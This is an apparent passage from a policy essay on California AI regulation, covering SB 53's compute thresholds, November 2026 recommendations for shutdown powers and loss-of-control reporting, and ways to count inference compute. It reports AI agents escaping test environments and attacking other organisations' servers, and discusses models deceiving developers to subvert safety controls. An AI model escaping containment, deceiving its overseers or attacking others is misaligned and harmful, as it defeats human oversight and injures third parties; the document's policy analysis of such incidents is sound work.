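Even a perfect annual review might leave out that second model, because the Department must keep the definition of a frontier model on models at the frontier of AI development, and the distilled model may be well behind it. SB 53's preamble, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves such models to future "additional legislation". A regulator could fully comply with the review clause and have no duty to track a dangerous ability as it spreads to smaller models.

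### California's recommendations of November 2026

Separate proposals in California might lead to that legislation. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI rules after AI agents from leading developers escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. The Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts.

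California's proposal recommends state safety standards, licensed independent evaluators and an emergency power to order a model's shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, though a developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The recommendations will not be binding until the legislature acts on them.

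Accounts differ on which developers the standards would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models, and Wiblin refers to every large frontier AI company. The headline recommendations do not include a new compute threshold. If legislators reuse SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, the new duties will also depend on its threshold of 10^26 operations.

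*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. That choice matters greatly in the hypothetical case, because a rule for all AI companies could require the small developer to have its model tested before publishing it, while a rule for large companies would not apply to it. Under either rule, the shutdown power would be of little use once others had copied the weights.

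The recommendations also bear on McCandlish's claim that relying on 10^26 operations left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. California's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's explanation that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold depends on what happened as well as which model did it.

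CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The National Law Review gives a longer list, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's safety controls. An intrusion into another company's servers that injures nobody falls outside most of these categories, even if the model responsible took 10^27 operations to train.

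The compute threshold could have mattered if the models had deceived OpenAI to escape, because that part of the definition of an incident requires no injury. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the models exceeded 10^26 operations, since companies rarely publish the figure. But the narrow definition is enough to explain why OpenAI didn't have to report the breach, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably not have changed that. McCandlish's example is therefore weaker than his general argument.

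OpenAI's own request to California supports this reading. Constantin reports that in August it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The November recommendations go further by requiring companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and by cutting the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

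At least one law applied to the breach. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents.

The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin sees two ways to avoid waiting until 2028. A law passed as an urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

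### Counting or reporting inference

The remaining proposal is to include the compute a model uses when it runs. The simplest version adds it to training compute. With N active parameters, D training tokens and T tokens written after release, the total is roughly:

C = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

A model with 90 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, takes about 10^24 FLOP to train. If customers then used it to generate 100 trillion tokens, this would add 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total past the European threshold, though the model would be no more capable than at its release. Total inference compute mostly measures how popular a model is, and the developer can't know it in advance.

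Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar difficulty with future models that keep learning while people use them. If the law counted all the compute used to run such a model as training compute, the threshold would cover so many models that it would no longer separate strong ones from weak ones.

A law could instead count the most compute a model may use on a single task. This is closer to what inference scaling changes, since a long attempt can succeed where a short one fails. But the regulator would need a rate for converting inference compute into training compute, which varies widely between tasks, and the user of an open-weight model sets the limit on compute per task.

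California's November report makes the more practical proposal of asking companies for information. Wiblin explains that companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Much of this research compute would go to inference, because agents that write code and plan experiments are models that have already been trained.

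These reports could reveal activity that a training threshold misses. A company that repeatedly used its best unreleased model to produce training material for the next would have to disclose that a growing share of its compute went to this work, if the law counted it as AI research. Wiblin warns that companies may relabel their work unless legislators define "AI research" carefully. He also notes that Becerra did not mention the cap when welcoming the report.

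Another weakness of a cap on the share is that it lets the amount of research grow. Under a 10 per cent cap, a company with 500,000 chips may use 50,000 of them for automated research. If it doubles its chips, it may use 100,000, and better algorithms will let each chip do more. Officials would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount of research steady, much as they would with a training threshold.

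None of this would affect the hypothetical company. It uses little inference of its own, and its model runs mostly on other people's chips after release. Even if the company had to file a quarterly report, the figures would show a small business with ordinary computing bills.
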